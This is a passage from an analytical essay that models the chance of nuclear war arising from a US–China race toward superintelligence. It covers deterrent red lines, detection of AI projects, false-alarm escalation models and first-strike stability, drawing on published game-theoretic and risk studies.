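The follower's red line is hard to draw because progress towards superintelligence is continuous, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Even the point at which AI systems begin to speed up their own development is not clearly defined. Delaney replies that vague lines can deter: nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia is more careful than it would be if nothing could provoke a response. Declaring a line makes the leader less likely to cross it, so fewer races reach the stage at which s applies. If the leader crosses anyway, the declaration raises s, because the follower has its reputation to defend. China has weakened this second effect by issuing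 many "final warnings" that it did not act on, and the United States might take another for a bluff.

The leader's red line deters an attack by raising its expected cost, e × C. A specific threat is more credible, but it also shows the attacker how far it can safely go. Mueller points out that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats in the past decade. A threat to reply in kind is credible but may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race may happily trade its own AI industry for its rival's. To deter that state, the leader has to threaten more than equal damage, but the worse the threat, the less credible it is as a response to a small attack.

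A threat to retaliate also works only if the attacker can be identified. A state could not fire missiles at American data centres anonymously, but it might expect to hide its role in a cyberattack, an assassination or arson. Retaliatory threats can therefore keep the chance of a missile strike low while doing little to deter covert attacks.

### Promises from the leader

The leader can also lower s by making defeat look less terrible, which reduces D in the attack condition. Patell and Guest explain that this is difficult because a promise of restraint has to bind a future government that holds far more power than the present one. A penalty that seems large today, such as damage to the country's reputation, may then look trivial. They call this the power shift problem. There is also a type shift problem, in which the people in charge or their intentions can change. A rival may trust today's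 leaders and still fear what overwhelming power would do to them or their successors.

Signals that are easy to send fail because an aggressive state would send them too and wait. Patell and Guest look instead for ways to make it difficult or impossible for the leading state to dominate others. One is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow. Others would use hardware to limit what the systems can do, or change who in government must approve their use. The most effective mechanisms depend on technologies that do not yet exist. Delaney doubts that anything the United States says before it wins could constrain it afterwards.

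The United States may not need China's complete trust to avert a missile strike. In the example where Chinese leaders valued subjugation at 100 and put all three of their beliefs at 90 per cent, D was 73. If American measures lowered only the third belief, that the United States would use its advantage to destroy China's independence, from 90 to 70 per cent, D would fall to 57, just below the break-even value for a missile strike. Covert sabotage would still be worthwhile, because its break-even value is 25.

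### A working range for s

A reasonable range for the chance of an overt missile or bomb attack on a nuclear-armed rival's project is 1 to 20 per cent per race window, with a central value of 5 per cent. The upper end is the historical rate for programmes in states without nuclear weapons, and suits an estimator who thinks fear of a decisive advantage cancels most of the deterrent effect of the target's arsenal. The central value is the estimate from the ten armed states. The lower end is based on Fearon's argument and Burdette and Demelash's judgement, neither of which includes a number. All three figures describe a one-off risk.

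For any deliberate attack, including cyberattacks and covert sabotage, s is much higher. Delaney's 60 per cent is one informed guess for a China that already expects to be disempowered. Scientists came under attack in 45 per cent of nuclear programmes, which is a roughly similar rate.

Each value of s needs an escalation probability for the same kind of attack. Suppose the chance of any attack is 60 per cent, made up of 5 per cent for missiles and 55 per cent for covert action, and the chance of nuclear escalation is 0.3 for missiles and 0.02 for covert action. The risk of nuclear war is then 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.55 × 0.02, or 2.6 per cent. Multiplying the whole 60 per cent by 0.3 gives 18 per cent, about seven times as much, because it applies the escalation probability for missiles to covert action as well.

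## The chance that the project is detected in time

A government will not attack a project it does not know about, so the detection probability d comes before s and e in the chain of events. Yet better detection can make war less likely, because a state that expects to be caught may never start the project, and a rival that can see a project is years from success has no reason to attack it yet.

Rivals often know that a project exists but not how close it is to success. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, note that the United States knew about the Soviet bomb programme, and Egypt about the Israeli one, long before either succeeded. They argue that the United States did not attack in the late 1940s partly because it expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build a bomb. An AI race is similar, since the leading companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI. In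 such a race, d is the chance that a rival learns, early enough to act, that a particular project is close to success. General alarm about AI can open a race window even if no rival has learned this.

### Secret arming and attacks on suspicion

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, treat the problem as a game between a state that may arm in secret, the target, and a rival that may attack to stop it. The game has two periods:

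1. The target decides whether to invest in a weapon that will make it stronger in the second period. Investing costs it k.
2. The rival looks for evidence. If the target is arming, the rival finds proof with probability p. If the target is not arming, the rival finds nothing.
3. The rival either attacks, which stops the weapon and costs the rival W, or offers a peaceful division of whatever the two states dispute.
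4. If there was no attack, the weapon arrives and the target can demand more. The shift in power is worth G to the target and costs the rival the same amount.

War is possible only if G is larger than both k and W. If G is smaller than k, arming is not worth the money. If G is smaller than W, an attack would harm the rival more than the weapon would, so the target arms and the rival does not attack. The comparison of G with W corresponds to the attack condition in the previous section, which assumed that the government already knew about the project.

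Suppose k is 1, W is 2 and G is 4. If the rival always finds proof, the target would pay 1 for a weapon that the rival would destroy before it arrived, so the target does not arm and the rival never has to carry out its threat. Full transparency therefore brings peace in the game, however large the shift in power. Imperfect detection can also deter the target. Secret arming goes unnoticed with probability 1 − p, so it is worth at most 4 × (1 − p), which is less than its cost of 1 when p is above 75 per cent.

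Below 75 per cent, neither state can afford to be predictable. If the target never armed, the rival would never attack without proof, and secret arming would pay. If the target always armed, the rival would always attack, and arming would be a waste. In equilibrium both states therefore act at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. In Debs and Monteiro's solution, the target arms with probability

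q = 1 / (p + (1 − p) × G/W)

and a rival that has found nothing keeps the peace with probability

r = k / ((1 − p) × G)

The total chance of war is 1 − (1 − q × p) × r. The table applies these formulas to the example.

| Chance of finding proof (p) | Target arms | Rival attacks without proof | War | Share of wars against a target that was not arming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
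| 50% | 67% | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 17% | 62% | 6% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

Better detection makes war less likely across the whole range, but up to the threshold it also makes arming more likely. The rival attacks without proof only if it thinks the target is at least 50 per cent likely to be arming (W/G). When intelligence is good, finding nothing lowers the rival's suspicion more, so the target can arm more often before that suspicion reaches 50 per cent.

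The chance of war then drops from 60 per cent to zero at the threshold. The change would be less sharp for real governments, because they do not know p or each other's costs exactly. The example still shows why small improvements in intelligence may do little to reduce the danger of war while a large one ends it.

In this game the rival never finds false evidence, so it attacks by mistake only when it finds no evidence but suspects a project anyway. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) analyse a similar game in which the intelligence service can also report a bomb that does not exist. False reports make up a larger share of alarms when fewer states are arming. Suppose one state in ten is arming and the service is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not a state is arming. It will correctly report 9 per cent of all states and falsely report another 9 per cent, so half of its alarms are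 wrong.

Debs and Monteiro show that peace can also fail when the game is repeated, even between very patient states. In this version, an attack prevents the target from arming only for a limited number of periods. The rival can instead offer the target a better deal in return for not arming. But after an attack the rival would no longer have to make these concessions, so a more generous deal makes attacking more attractive.

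### The Iraq War

*What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) applies the theory to the American invasion of 2003. The US government expected a nuclear-armed Iraq to be far harder to deter or overthrow, and after the easy victory of 1991 it expected few losses in a war against a non-nuclear Iraq. In the terms of the game, G was large and W was small. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had also made the administration less confident that its intelligence services would detect a threat in time. Iraq let inspectors back in after September 2002, for the first time in nearly four years, but the results were ambiguous. The United States invaded and found no nuclear weapons programme.

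North Korea did have a nuclear programme, but the United States did not attack the country. Debs and Monteiro argue that war would have been more harmful, since North Korea could do heavy damage to the United States and its allies with conventional weapons. They also argue that a North Korean bomb would have changed less, because the United States already had few options against North Korea.

The political scientist David Lake thinks error and self-deception explain more of the war. In his view, the US government ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programme, and Saddam Hussein misjudged American resolve while trying to impress Iran and domestic enemies. Debs and Monteiro reply that a rational government with the same fears might have taken the same risk. They concede that their theory cannot explain why the administration thought an Iraqi bomb would change so much.

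Who is right may not matter much for an estimate of d. If leaders discount evidence that a country has disarmed, better inspections will not reassure them. The p that determines their behaviour is the chance that they receive evidence and believe it, which can be much lower than the chance that an inspector finds it.

### How suspicion grows when nothing is found

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) also accounts for the programme's progress. In its model, a nuclear programme has to complete two stages. Each year, it finishes the first with probability ε (epsilon) or, once in the second, finishes that with probability λ (lambda). The rival has a probability σ (sigma) each year of learning which stage the programme is in. If attacking a second-stage programme is worthwhile, the rival attacks as soon as it learns that the programme has reached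 that stage. If the rival learns that the programme is still in the first stage, its suspicion returns to zero.

Each year without news makes the rival more confident that the programme has reached its second stage. Suppose the annual chance of entering that stage, ε, is 20 per cent, and the annual chance of success once there, λ, is 10 per cent. After one year, the programme is still in the first stage with probability 0.8, and in the second but unfinished with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The remaining 0.02 is the chance that it has succeeded, which the model assumes everyone would notice. If there is no news, the rival therefore puts the chance of a second-stage programme at 0.18 / 0.98, or 18 per cent. This rises to 32 per cent after two years without news, 43 per cent after three and 52 per cent after four. A rival that attacks once the chance reaches 50 per cent would therefore attack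 after four years, when there would still be a 48 per cent chance that the programme was in the first stage.

If the second stage is quicker than the first, the rival's suspicion that the programme is in the second stage levels off. With ε at 10 per cent and λ at 20 per cent, it never exceeds 44 per cent, because a programme that had reached the second stage would probably have succeeded by now and everyone would know. This reasoning may not apply to AI, since a company can finish a powerful model and keep it for internal use. If the rival could not observe success, then after five years without news it would have to estimate a 41 per cent chance that the programme was past the first stage, finished or not. When success is visible, the chance of an unfinished second-stage programme after the same five years is 26 per cent.

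Better monitoring (a higher σ) makes the rival more likely to catch an advanced programme and attack it, but also more likely to learn that a programme is still at an early stage and wait. Bas and Coe find that mistaken attacks generally become rarer. The total chance of war tends to fall where monitoring starts out poor and the rival is impatient, and to rise elsewhere. When war becomes less likely, proliferation can become more likely, because a reassured rival gives the programme more time. Bas and Coe therefore warn that policies meant to prevent proliferation by improving monitoring may encourage it.

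When progress speeds up because ε or λ rises a little, the programme is more likely to succeed before the rival acts. But a large rise usually leads the rival to act sooner, making the programme less likely to succeed than it was at the slower pace. If this applies to AI, a sharp acceleration would make attacks on suspicion more likely even if the quality of intelligence stayed the same.

The historical record fits the prediction that rivals wait until a programme seems close to success. In Bas and Coe's peacetime results, as reported in Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, attacks followed in about 6 per cent of cases where intelligence estimates put success less than four years away, and in 1.9 per cent of other cases. Governments were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near.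 Because the evidence has gaps, Bas and Coe had to rely mainly on American intelligence estimates, even where the likely attacker was Israel or the Soviet Union, and they assumed that the United States or its allies seriously considered attacking Libya in 2003 and Iran in 2003 and 2005.

### A toy case

A simple formula shows how detection can both raise and lower the risk. Suppose a state attempts a secret project with probability 1 − d, because a higher chance of discovery puts it off. The rival discovers a project with probability

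d × (1 − d)

This is 16 per cent when d is 0.2 or 0.8, and peaks at 25 per cent when d is 0.5. Few of the many projects are discovered when d is low, and there are few projects to discover when d is high.

False suspicion adds a separate term. If the rival wrongly suspects a share f of the states that have no project, and a share d of states have none, the chance that it believes it has found a project is

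d × (1 − d) + f × d

With f at 10 per cent, this is 30 per cent when d is 0.5. It is still 10 per cent when d is 1, because every state abstains and the rival wrongly suspects one in ten of them. Detecting more real projects doesn't help innocent states unless it also reduces false alarms.

The peak at 0.5 depends on attempts falling steadily as detection improves. In Debs and Monteiro's game, attempts instead rise until the detection rate reaches a threshold of 75 per cent. The chance that a project is attempted and discovered therefore climbs to 60 per cent just below that threshold, then drops to zero.

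American and Chinese companies are building advanced AI systems in public, and fear of discovery has not stopped them, so neither pattern describes AI at present. As long as that is true, the factor 1 − d stays close to 1, and better detection of advanced projects mainly creates more occasions for an attack. If the threat of sabotage restrained the leader, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, the downward half of the curve would return. Better detection could also help without deterring anyone, by showing rivals that a project is not as close as they feared.

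### A race between concealment and detection

Technology can change d during the window. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model this for covert nuclear programmes. Their index is P − D, where P is the ability of states to hide such programmes and D is the world's ability to detect them. It starts at 20 − 50 = −30, meaning that detection currently has the advantage. They offer the index as a heuristic for comparing policies, not as a forecast.

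Concealment grows smoothly because it draws on commercial technology, AI included. The model uses an S-shaped (logistic) curve with a ceiling of 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5 × exp(−g × t))

where g is the growth rate and t the time in years. Detection improves in steps, because governments and inspectorates have tended to upgrade after a crisis. It rises by 5 points in year 3 and by 4 in year 7. The index then determines the chance of detecting a programme:

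Chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + exp(0.4 × (P − D)))

The 0.10 is a minimum, because some programmes will be discovered however well states hide them. The formula gives an 89 per cent chance of detection in time when detection is 5 points ahead of concealment, and 21 per cent when it is 5 points behind. The results therefore depend mostly on when concealment overtakes detection, and hardly at all on detection's current lead.

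Allison and Herzog estimate that states worldwide attempt 0.05 covert programmes a year, based on a 0.5 per cent annual chance for each of about ten technically capable states. As a check, they count the covert programmes discovered since 1991, which come to 0.06 a year if they exclude two that began earlier. This count omits any undiscovered programmes.

Concealment grows at one of three rates. In "Limited AI", it doubles every 36 months, and language models level off at about the ability of capable graduate students. It doubles every 25 months in "Disruptive AI" and every 7 months in "Transformative AI". Each scenario also has a version with a "moonshot" investment in detection, which adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 and makes detection more sensitive to the gap. A final variation adds opportunism, with states becoming up to four times as likely to try to build nuclear weapons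 covertly once concealment is far ahead. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt, or "breakout", within ten years.

| Scenario | Existing trend in detection | With moonshot | With opportunism | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

In expected numbers of undetected breakouts, the first column is 0.17, 0.26 and 0.40. Opportunism raises the last figure to 1.44.

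The moonshot makes almost no difference in the transformative scenario because it is too slow. Under the model's formulas, concealment overtakes detection after about 13 months without the moonshot and 17 months with it. In the limited scenario, concealment would take over six years to catch up without the moonshot, and the moonshot keeps detection ahead for the whole decade. Allison and Herzog conclude that when concealment grows quickly, bringing an upgrade forward by two years helps more than doubling its size does.

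The results are sensitive to how strongly opportunism raises the number of attempts, which is a guess. Allison and Herzog also write that raising the detection floor from 10 to 15 per cent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, which looks wrong. By their own formula, this lowers the chance of escaping detection from 90 to 85 per cent, which would cut the risk by only about 6 per cent.

The seven-month doubling time was meant as an upper bound, but AI task horizons now double in about half that time. States are not necessarily getting better at hiding nuclear programmes at the same pace, since building a bomb still takes materials and factories. The model also concerns a different kind of project. But in it, d can fall from near certainty to a small chance within a year or two, so an estimator of risk in an AI race should not assume that today's value will last.

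Undetected nuclear programmes would also probably raise the background risk b by increasing the number of nuclear-armed states, even though nobody would attack a programme they had not noticed.

### From an annual chance to a chance over the window

An intelligence service that has a chance a of detecting a project in any one year will detect it within n years with probability 1 − (1 − a)^n. But detection helps an attacker only if enough time remains to confirm the evidence, decide and prepare. If that takes m years, the chance of detection in time is

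d = 1 − (1 − a)^(n − m)

and d is zero if the project succeeds within m years. The table assumes a 30 per cent chance of detection per year and nine months to prepare an attack.

| Years in which the project shows signs of being close | Detected before success | Detected in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 36% |
| 3 | 66% | 55% |
| 5 | 83% | 78% |

The time a rival needs to prepare an attack matters little if the project is long, but almost rules out an attack if the project is short. If an intelligence explosion compressed the last stage of an AI project into a few months, d would be close to zero unless the rival had already prepared its attack. A government that foresees this has a reason to prepare early and to act on weaker evidence.

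Nobody knows beforehand how long the last stage will take. If it ends at random, detection and completion compete in each period, much as catastrophe and the closing of the window did in the section on length. Using the λ and σ of Bas and Coe, and ignoring preparation time, the rival detects the last stage before it ends with probability

d = σ × (1 − λ) / (λ + σ − λ × σ)

If the annual chance of detection, σ, is 30 per cent, then the chance that the project is detected in time, d, is 73 per cent when the last stage has a 10 per cent chance of ending each year, and 23 per cent when it has a 50 per cent chance.

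These formulas leave out another benefit of early detection. If two governments know about a project five years ahead, they can negotiate, and the weaker one can try to catch up. With only a year's notice, there are few options besides attacking or accepting the project.

### What outsiders can see of an AI project

Nuclear inspectors focus on uranium and plutonium production, which requires large plants that give off detectable traces. As Allison and Herzog explain, assembling a weapon is much harder to observe because it can happen in a small laboratory. Similarly, the computing power behind an AI project is easy to detect, but the ideas and finished models are not.

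A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city. It needs substations, cooling equipment, building permits and often its own power plant. Commercial satellites now provide high-resolution images every day, and heat-sensing satellites can detect reactors and enrichment plants. Large data centres are at least as easy to find. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American campaign group, published aerial thermal images of xAI's data centre in Memphis that showed 33 gas turbines giving off heat, though the company had applied to run only 15 there. If campaigners with a hired aircraft can estimate a data centre's power supply, a major intelligence service can too.

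The number of chips is also fairly easy to estimate, because a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones and report their sales. It is harder to learn what the chips are used for. The same building can train a new model, run experiments or answer questions from customers, and these uses look the same in an image of the roof. A rival could therefore mistake an ordinary commercial expansion for an attempt at a decisive advantage. False suspicion is a bigger problem for AI than it was for most nuclear programmes, because few countries built plutonium plants to serve a consumer market.

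Hardware also becomes a poorer guide as algorithms improve. A bomb needs a certain amount of uranium or plutonium, but the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones with much less computing power than many observers had thought necessary. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. DeepSeek had published a description of the underlying model and its training a month earlier, so investors had missed the significance of public information. A government that judged Chinese progress by counting chips would also have underestimated it.

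A secret project can be detected through its researchers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. That inference would not work for AI today, because the leading companies already keep most of their important methods secret. Staff size is also becoming less informative. METR attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI's contribution to research, so a project could accelerate greatly without hiring anyone.

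Internal models are the hardest part to observe and the most important. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and that it did not plan to release a model with that level of ability for months. Outsiders knew about the model only because the company chose to tell them. A foreign government could learn little about how close Anthropic was to a breakthrough even from METR's study of the company, which drew on internal data, because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence before publication.

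Spies may do much better. The same poor security that could let China steal an American model would also let it read the test results. So d may be high now and fall as the companies improve their security. Better security would protect against theft and make a well-informed attack less likely, but it would leave rivals to guess. Debs and Monteiro's game shows how guessing can lead to attacks on states that are not arming.

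### A working range for d

The chance that China knows which American companies are racing, and roughly where their data centres are, is close to 100 per cent, and so is the chance that the United States knows the same about Chinese companies. Each country is much less likely to learn in time that one of the other's companies is close to a decisive advantage.

Past nuclear programmes give a rough idea of the annual rate of detection. Syria's covert programme began in 2001, and in the account Bas and Coe use, the United States discovered the reactor site in 2005. A four-year wait corresponds to about a 25 per cent chance of detection each year. Iraq's large programme before 1991 went mostly undetected for longer, while the Soviet Union tracked South Africa's closely enough to find its test site. An AI company has thousands of employees, as well as commercial partners and weak computer security,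 so a rate of 30 to 60 per cent a year seems reasonable for a capable intelligence service. This range is a judgement, and there is no record of AI projects yet to test it against.

Suppose an attack takes nine months to prepare and signs of an approaching breakthrough last two to three years, in line with the warning time suggested by METR's time horizons. At those rates, d is between 36 and 87 per cent, or roughly 35 to 90 per cent, with a central value of 60 per cent. If the signs last only a year, d falls to between 9 and 20 per cent.

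False suspicion needs its own term, because the window can open when no project is close to success. Let n now stand for the chance that a project really is close, and f for the chance that the rival wrongly concludes that one is close when none is. The chance of an attack during the window is then

s × (n × d + (1 − n) × f)

With s at 5 per cent, n at 0.5, d at 0.6 and f at 0.2, the formula gives a risk of 2 per cent, a quarter of which is the risk of an attack on a project that was not close to success. The formula uses the same s for true and false beliefs, since leaders act on what they believe. If false beliefs usually rest on weaker evidence, leaders may hesitate longer, and s should be lower in the second term.

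## The chance that a crisis or an attack becomes nuclear war

The crisis multiplier m applies to crises that begin without an attack on the project, and the escalation probability e applies after an attack. Both depend on how quickly each side is prepared to launch nuclear weapons and how many of its weapons it expects to survive a first strike.

### From a false alarm to a launch

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled how the United States or Russia could start an inadvertent nuclear war, in which one side wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. The model leaves out deliberate first strikes and unauthorised launches.

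American officers handle a possible attack in three stages, and the model treats Russian procedures as equivalent:

1. A satellite or a radar picks up something that looks like a missile launch. Operators hold a Missile Display Conference and investigate.
2. If another type of sensor confirms the signal, they call a Threat Assessment Conference.
3. If they have high confidence in the warning, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president, who has to decide whether to launch before incoming warheads could disrupt a coordinated response.

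As far as the public knows, no American alarm has reached the third stage. A Russian alarm reached it in 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine. Russia's leaders considered responding and decided against it.

Barrett and colleagues assume that Russia and the United States rely on launch under attack in calm periods, which requires signals from both satellites and radar, and switch to launch on warning in a crisis, which requires only one of the two. In the most likely case in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), the switch gives Russian leaders 16 minutes instead of 11 to respond to land-based missiles, and American leaders 20 instead of 15. But it also removes the requirement for a second signal, which catches most false alarms.

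Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer whose work the model draws on, reported that the American warning centre gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence. Signs of an attack from any two were enough for high confidence that one was under way. In a crisis, intelligence would already point to war, so one faulty sensor could supply the second sign. Officers were also prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. Analysts still disagree about when the two countries have used each posture, and the governments may want their rivals to remain uncertain.

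Barrett and colleagues organise these possibilities in a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of failures lead to a disaster. In a calm period, a mistaken war requires a two-sensor alarm that reaches the third stage and a decision to launch. In a crisis, a one-sensor alarm can also lead to one if nobody explains the alarm before time runs out. A nuclear terrorist attack could also look like an attack by the other country.

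The model treats alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that they arrive independently and at random around a constant average rate. Where several conditions must all hold, their probabilities multiply the rate of alarms. Where any of several routes would be enough, their rates add up. The total rate of mistaken wars is therefore

x = Σ xᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …

where xᵢ is the rate of one type of alarm and each p is the chance that one of the further conditions holds. The total converts into a probability like any other hazard rate.

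| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0–6% a year, most likely 2% |
| Length of a crisis | 13–30 days |
| One-sensor alarms in each country | 43–255 a year |
| Two-sensor alarms in each country | 0 or 2 a year |
| Average time to explain a one-sensor alarm | 1–6 minutes, most likely 3.5 |
| Chance that leaders launch if an alarm reaches them in a calm period | 0–100%, mean 33% |
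| Chance that leaders launch if an alarm reaches them in a crisis | 0–100%, mean 50% |

The figures for crises come from the Cuban missile crisis and Hellman's count of similar events. The alarm rates come from American records for 1977 to 1983, because the United States has published nothing comparable since the mid-1980s. The estimated chances of a launch rest on almost no evidence. Every value is initially treated as equally likely, both for calm periods and for crises. The estimate for calm periods is then updated on a single case, the Norwegian rocket, but there was no case with which to update the estimate for crises.

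Average values show roughly how the calm branch works. The two countries together have about 1.7 two-sensor alarms a year, or 63 over the model's 37 years. If none of those reached leaders, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 65 chance that the next one will. If an alarm that reaches leaders has a one-third chance of causing a launch, the risk is 1.7 × 1/65 × 1/3, or about 0.9 per cent a year.

One-sensor alarms matter more in a crisis. Each country averages 143 a year, so a three-week crisis would bring about 17 across the two countries. If operators need y minutes on average to explain an alarm and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that the alarm is still unexplained when time runs out is exp(−w/y). For an apparent land-based missile heading for Russia, w is 16 and y is 3.5, so the chance is 1 per cent. For an apparent missile from a submarine near the Russian coast, w is close to zero,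 so the chance is close to 100 per cent.

### What the model shows

Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input from its range. They also ran a version in which leaders never believe an alarm in a calm period.

| When leaders might launch by mistake | Mean, per cent a year | Median, per cent a year | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In calm periods and crises | 2 | 0.9 | 0.02–7 |
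| Only in crises | 1 | 0.3 | 0.001–5 |

They then tested two remedies. Each country could keep its missile submarines far enough from the other's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. Or each could secretly take its forces off alert half the time, so an enemy would never know when it was safe to attack.

| Measure | Median risk if leaders might launch at any time, per cent a year | Median risk if they might launch only in crises, per cent a year |
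|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Both move their submarines | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| One country lowers its alert half the time | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Both lower their alert half the time | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Moving the submarines helps so much because it gives operators time to explain alarms when they would otherwise have none. In line with this, the uncertain inputs that most influenced the results were decision times, the number of two-sensor alarms, the chance that an alarm points to a land-based missile instead of a submarine, and the chance that leaders launch. Nuclear terrorism had little influence, although its probability was very uncertain.

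The absolute figures are probably too high. The median for this one route to war, between these two countries, is nearly four times the expert median for nuclear catastrophe of every kind. It is about the same as Hellman's estimate for all routes. The mean is below the upper bound derived from the years without nuclear war, but that bound excludes very little. The assumed chances of a launch explain much of the excess. The one-in-three chance that leaders would start a nuclear war over a mistaken alarm in peacetime is based on only one case. Barrett and colleagues say several inputs are probably overestimates, though the model also omits many ways for things to go wrong. They advise readers to trust the ranges and trends more than any single value.

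### From crises to the crisis multiplier

The comparison between calm periods and crises is more reliable than the estimate of absolute risk. If the modeled chance that leaders launch is ten times too high in both calm periods and crises, the total risk is a tenth of the estimate, but the share that comes from crises is unchanged.

Crises occur at an average rate of 2.7 per cent a year and last an average of 21.5 days (0.059 years), so they take up about 0.16 per cent of the time (0.027 × 0.059). But they account for half of the mean risk, so a day of crisis is more than 600 times as dangerous as a calm day. Dividing the mean crisis risk of 1 per cent a year by the crisis rate gives a 37 per cent chance that a crisis ends in inadvertent war, which is close to the lower of the odds that Kennedy gave for the Cuban crisis. Using medians instead of means gives a chance of about 12 per cent.

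If crises carry a share c of the background risk, and the race multiplies their rate by k, then

m = 1 − c + c × k

| Effect of the race on the crisis rate | m if crises carry a third of the risk | m if they carry half | m if they carry all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Triples it | 1.7 | 2 | 3 |
| Raises it ninefold | 3.7 | 5 | 9 |

Crises account for a third of the risk according to the medians and half according to the means. For nuclear war as a whole, the share is probably higher, because hardly any government would start a deliberate nuclear war without a crisis first. If the share is half, a race that triples the crisis rate doubles the risk, and a ninefold rise in the crisis rate multiplies the risk by five.

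Tripling the rate would mean an 8 per cent chance of a major crisis each year, or an average of 0.4 crises over five years. That is easy to imagine in a race that frightens both sides. A ninefold rise would mean something on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis about every four years, which is hard to believe unless the race coincides with a confrontation over something else, such as Taiwan.

Experts' forecasts for the United States and China are a partial check. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) combined judgements from two workshops and put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2030 at 1.3 per cent. The estimate was 3.4 per cent if the United States deployed nuclear weapons in the region, about three times the 1.1 per cent estimated if it did not.

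The same forecasts imply a surprisingly low nuclear risk from a war over Taiwan. The chance of a nuclear exchange was 2.0 per cent if China attacked and took the island, and 1.5 per cent if it attacked and failed. These numbers are low because, in this calculation, a war raises the nuclear risk only by making an American nuclear deployment more likely, and the fighting itself adds nothing. The experts put the chance of a deployment at 38 per cent if China took the island, and 0.38 × 3.4 + 0.62 × 1.1 comes to 2.0. The same sum with the 15 per cent chance of deployment after a failed attack gives about 1.5. The true effect of a war must be larger. The median expert in the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues expected an invasion to multiply the risk of catastrophe by 2.3.

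If m applies only to the US–Chinese share of b, which is 10 to 15 per cent, an m of 2 multiplies the total by only 1.1 to 1.15, and an m of 5 by 1.4 to 1.6. But a decisive American advantage would threaten Russia too, and US–Russian crises account for much more of b.

### First-strike stability

Crises are more dangerous when each side would be better off striking first than being struck. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defines first-strike stability as a situation where neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first in a crisis. This is a stricter test than deterrence, because a government that would never choose war in a calm period may still attack if it thinks war is coming anyway.

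The calculation compares two costs. Let F be the damage a state suffers if it strikes first and the enemy retaliates with its surviving weapons. Let S be the damage if the enemy strikes first. A government that puts the chance of an imminent enemy attack at q expects waiting to cost q × S, so striking first looks better when q is greater than F/S. Kent and Thaler's index multiplies the two states' ratios:

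Index = (F/S for one side) × (F/S for the other)

An index of 1 means that nobody gains by going first, and an index near zero means that going first makes an enormous difference.

Suppose 500 warheads would land on the cities of a state that is struck first, and that n warheads destroy a fraction 1 − exp(−n/100) of a society. Each of the first few dozen warheads therefore does much more damage than each of the last few. The table shows the effect of changing the number of warheads that survive to retaliate.

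| Case | Retaliating warheads that land | F/S | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most weapons on both sides are safe | 400 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Most weapons on both sides are vulnerable | 140 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| As above, but each side can intercept 100 warheads | 40 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Each side can find nearly all of the other's weapons | 20 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Only one side can find nearly all of the other's weapons; neither has defences | 20 against one side, 140 against the other | 0.18 and 0.76 | 0.14 |

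In the safest case, a leader would have to be 99 per cent sure of an enemy attack before striking first made sense. If each side could find nearly all of the other's weapons, 18 per cent would be enough, and either government might reach that level of suspicion during a crisis.

Missile defence makes things worse in this example because it is most useful to the state that strikes first. Interceptors that can stop 100 warheads would stop only a fifth of a full attack of 500, but most of a retaliation by 140. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, judged the balance between the superpowers to be robust at the time but concluded that nationwide missile defences on either side would generally erode it.

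### Whether AI could expose hidden weapons

An AI race would most change the chance that a crisis or an attack becomes nuclear war if AI could find submarines and mobile missiles or make missile defence work. Winter-Levy and Lalwani discuss each possibility in their interview with 80,000 Hours.

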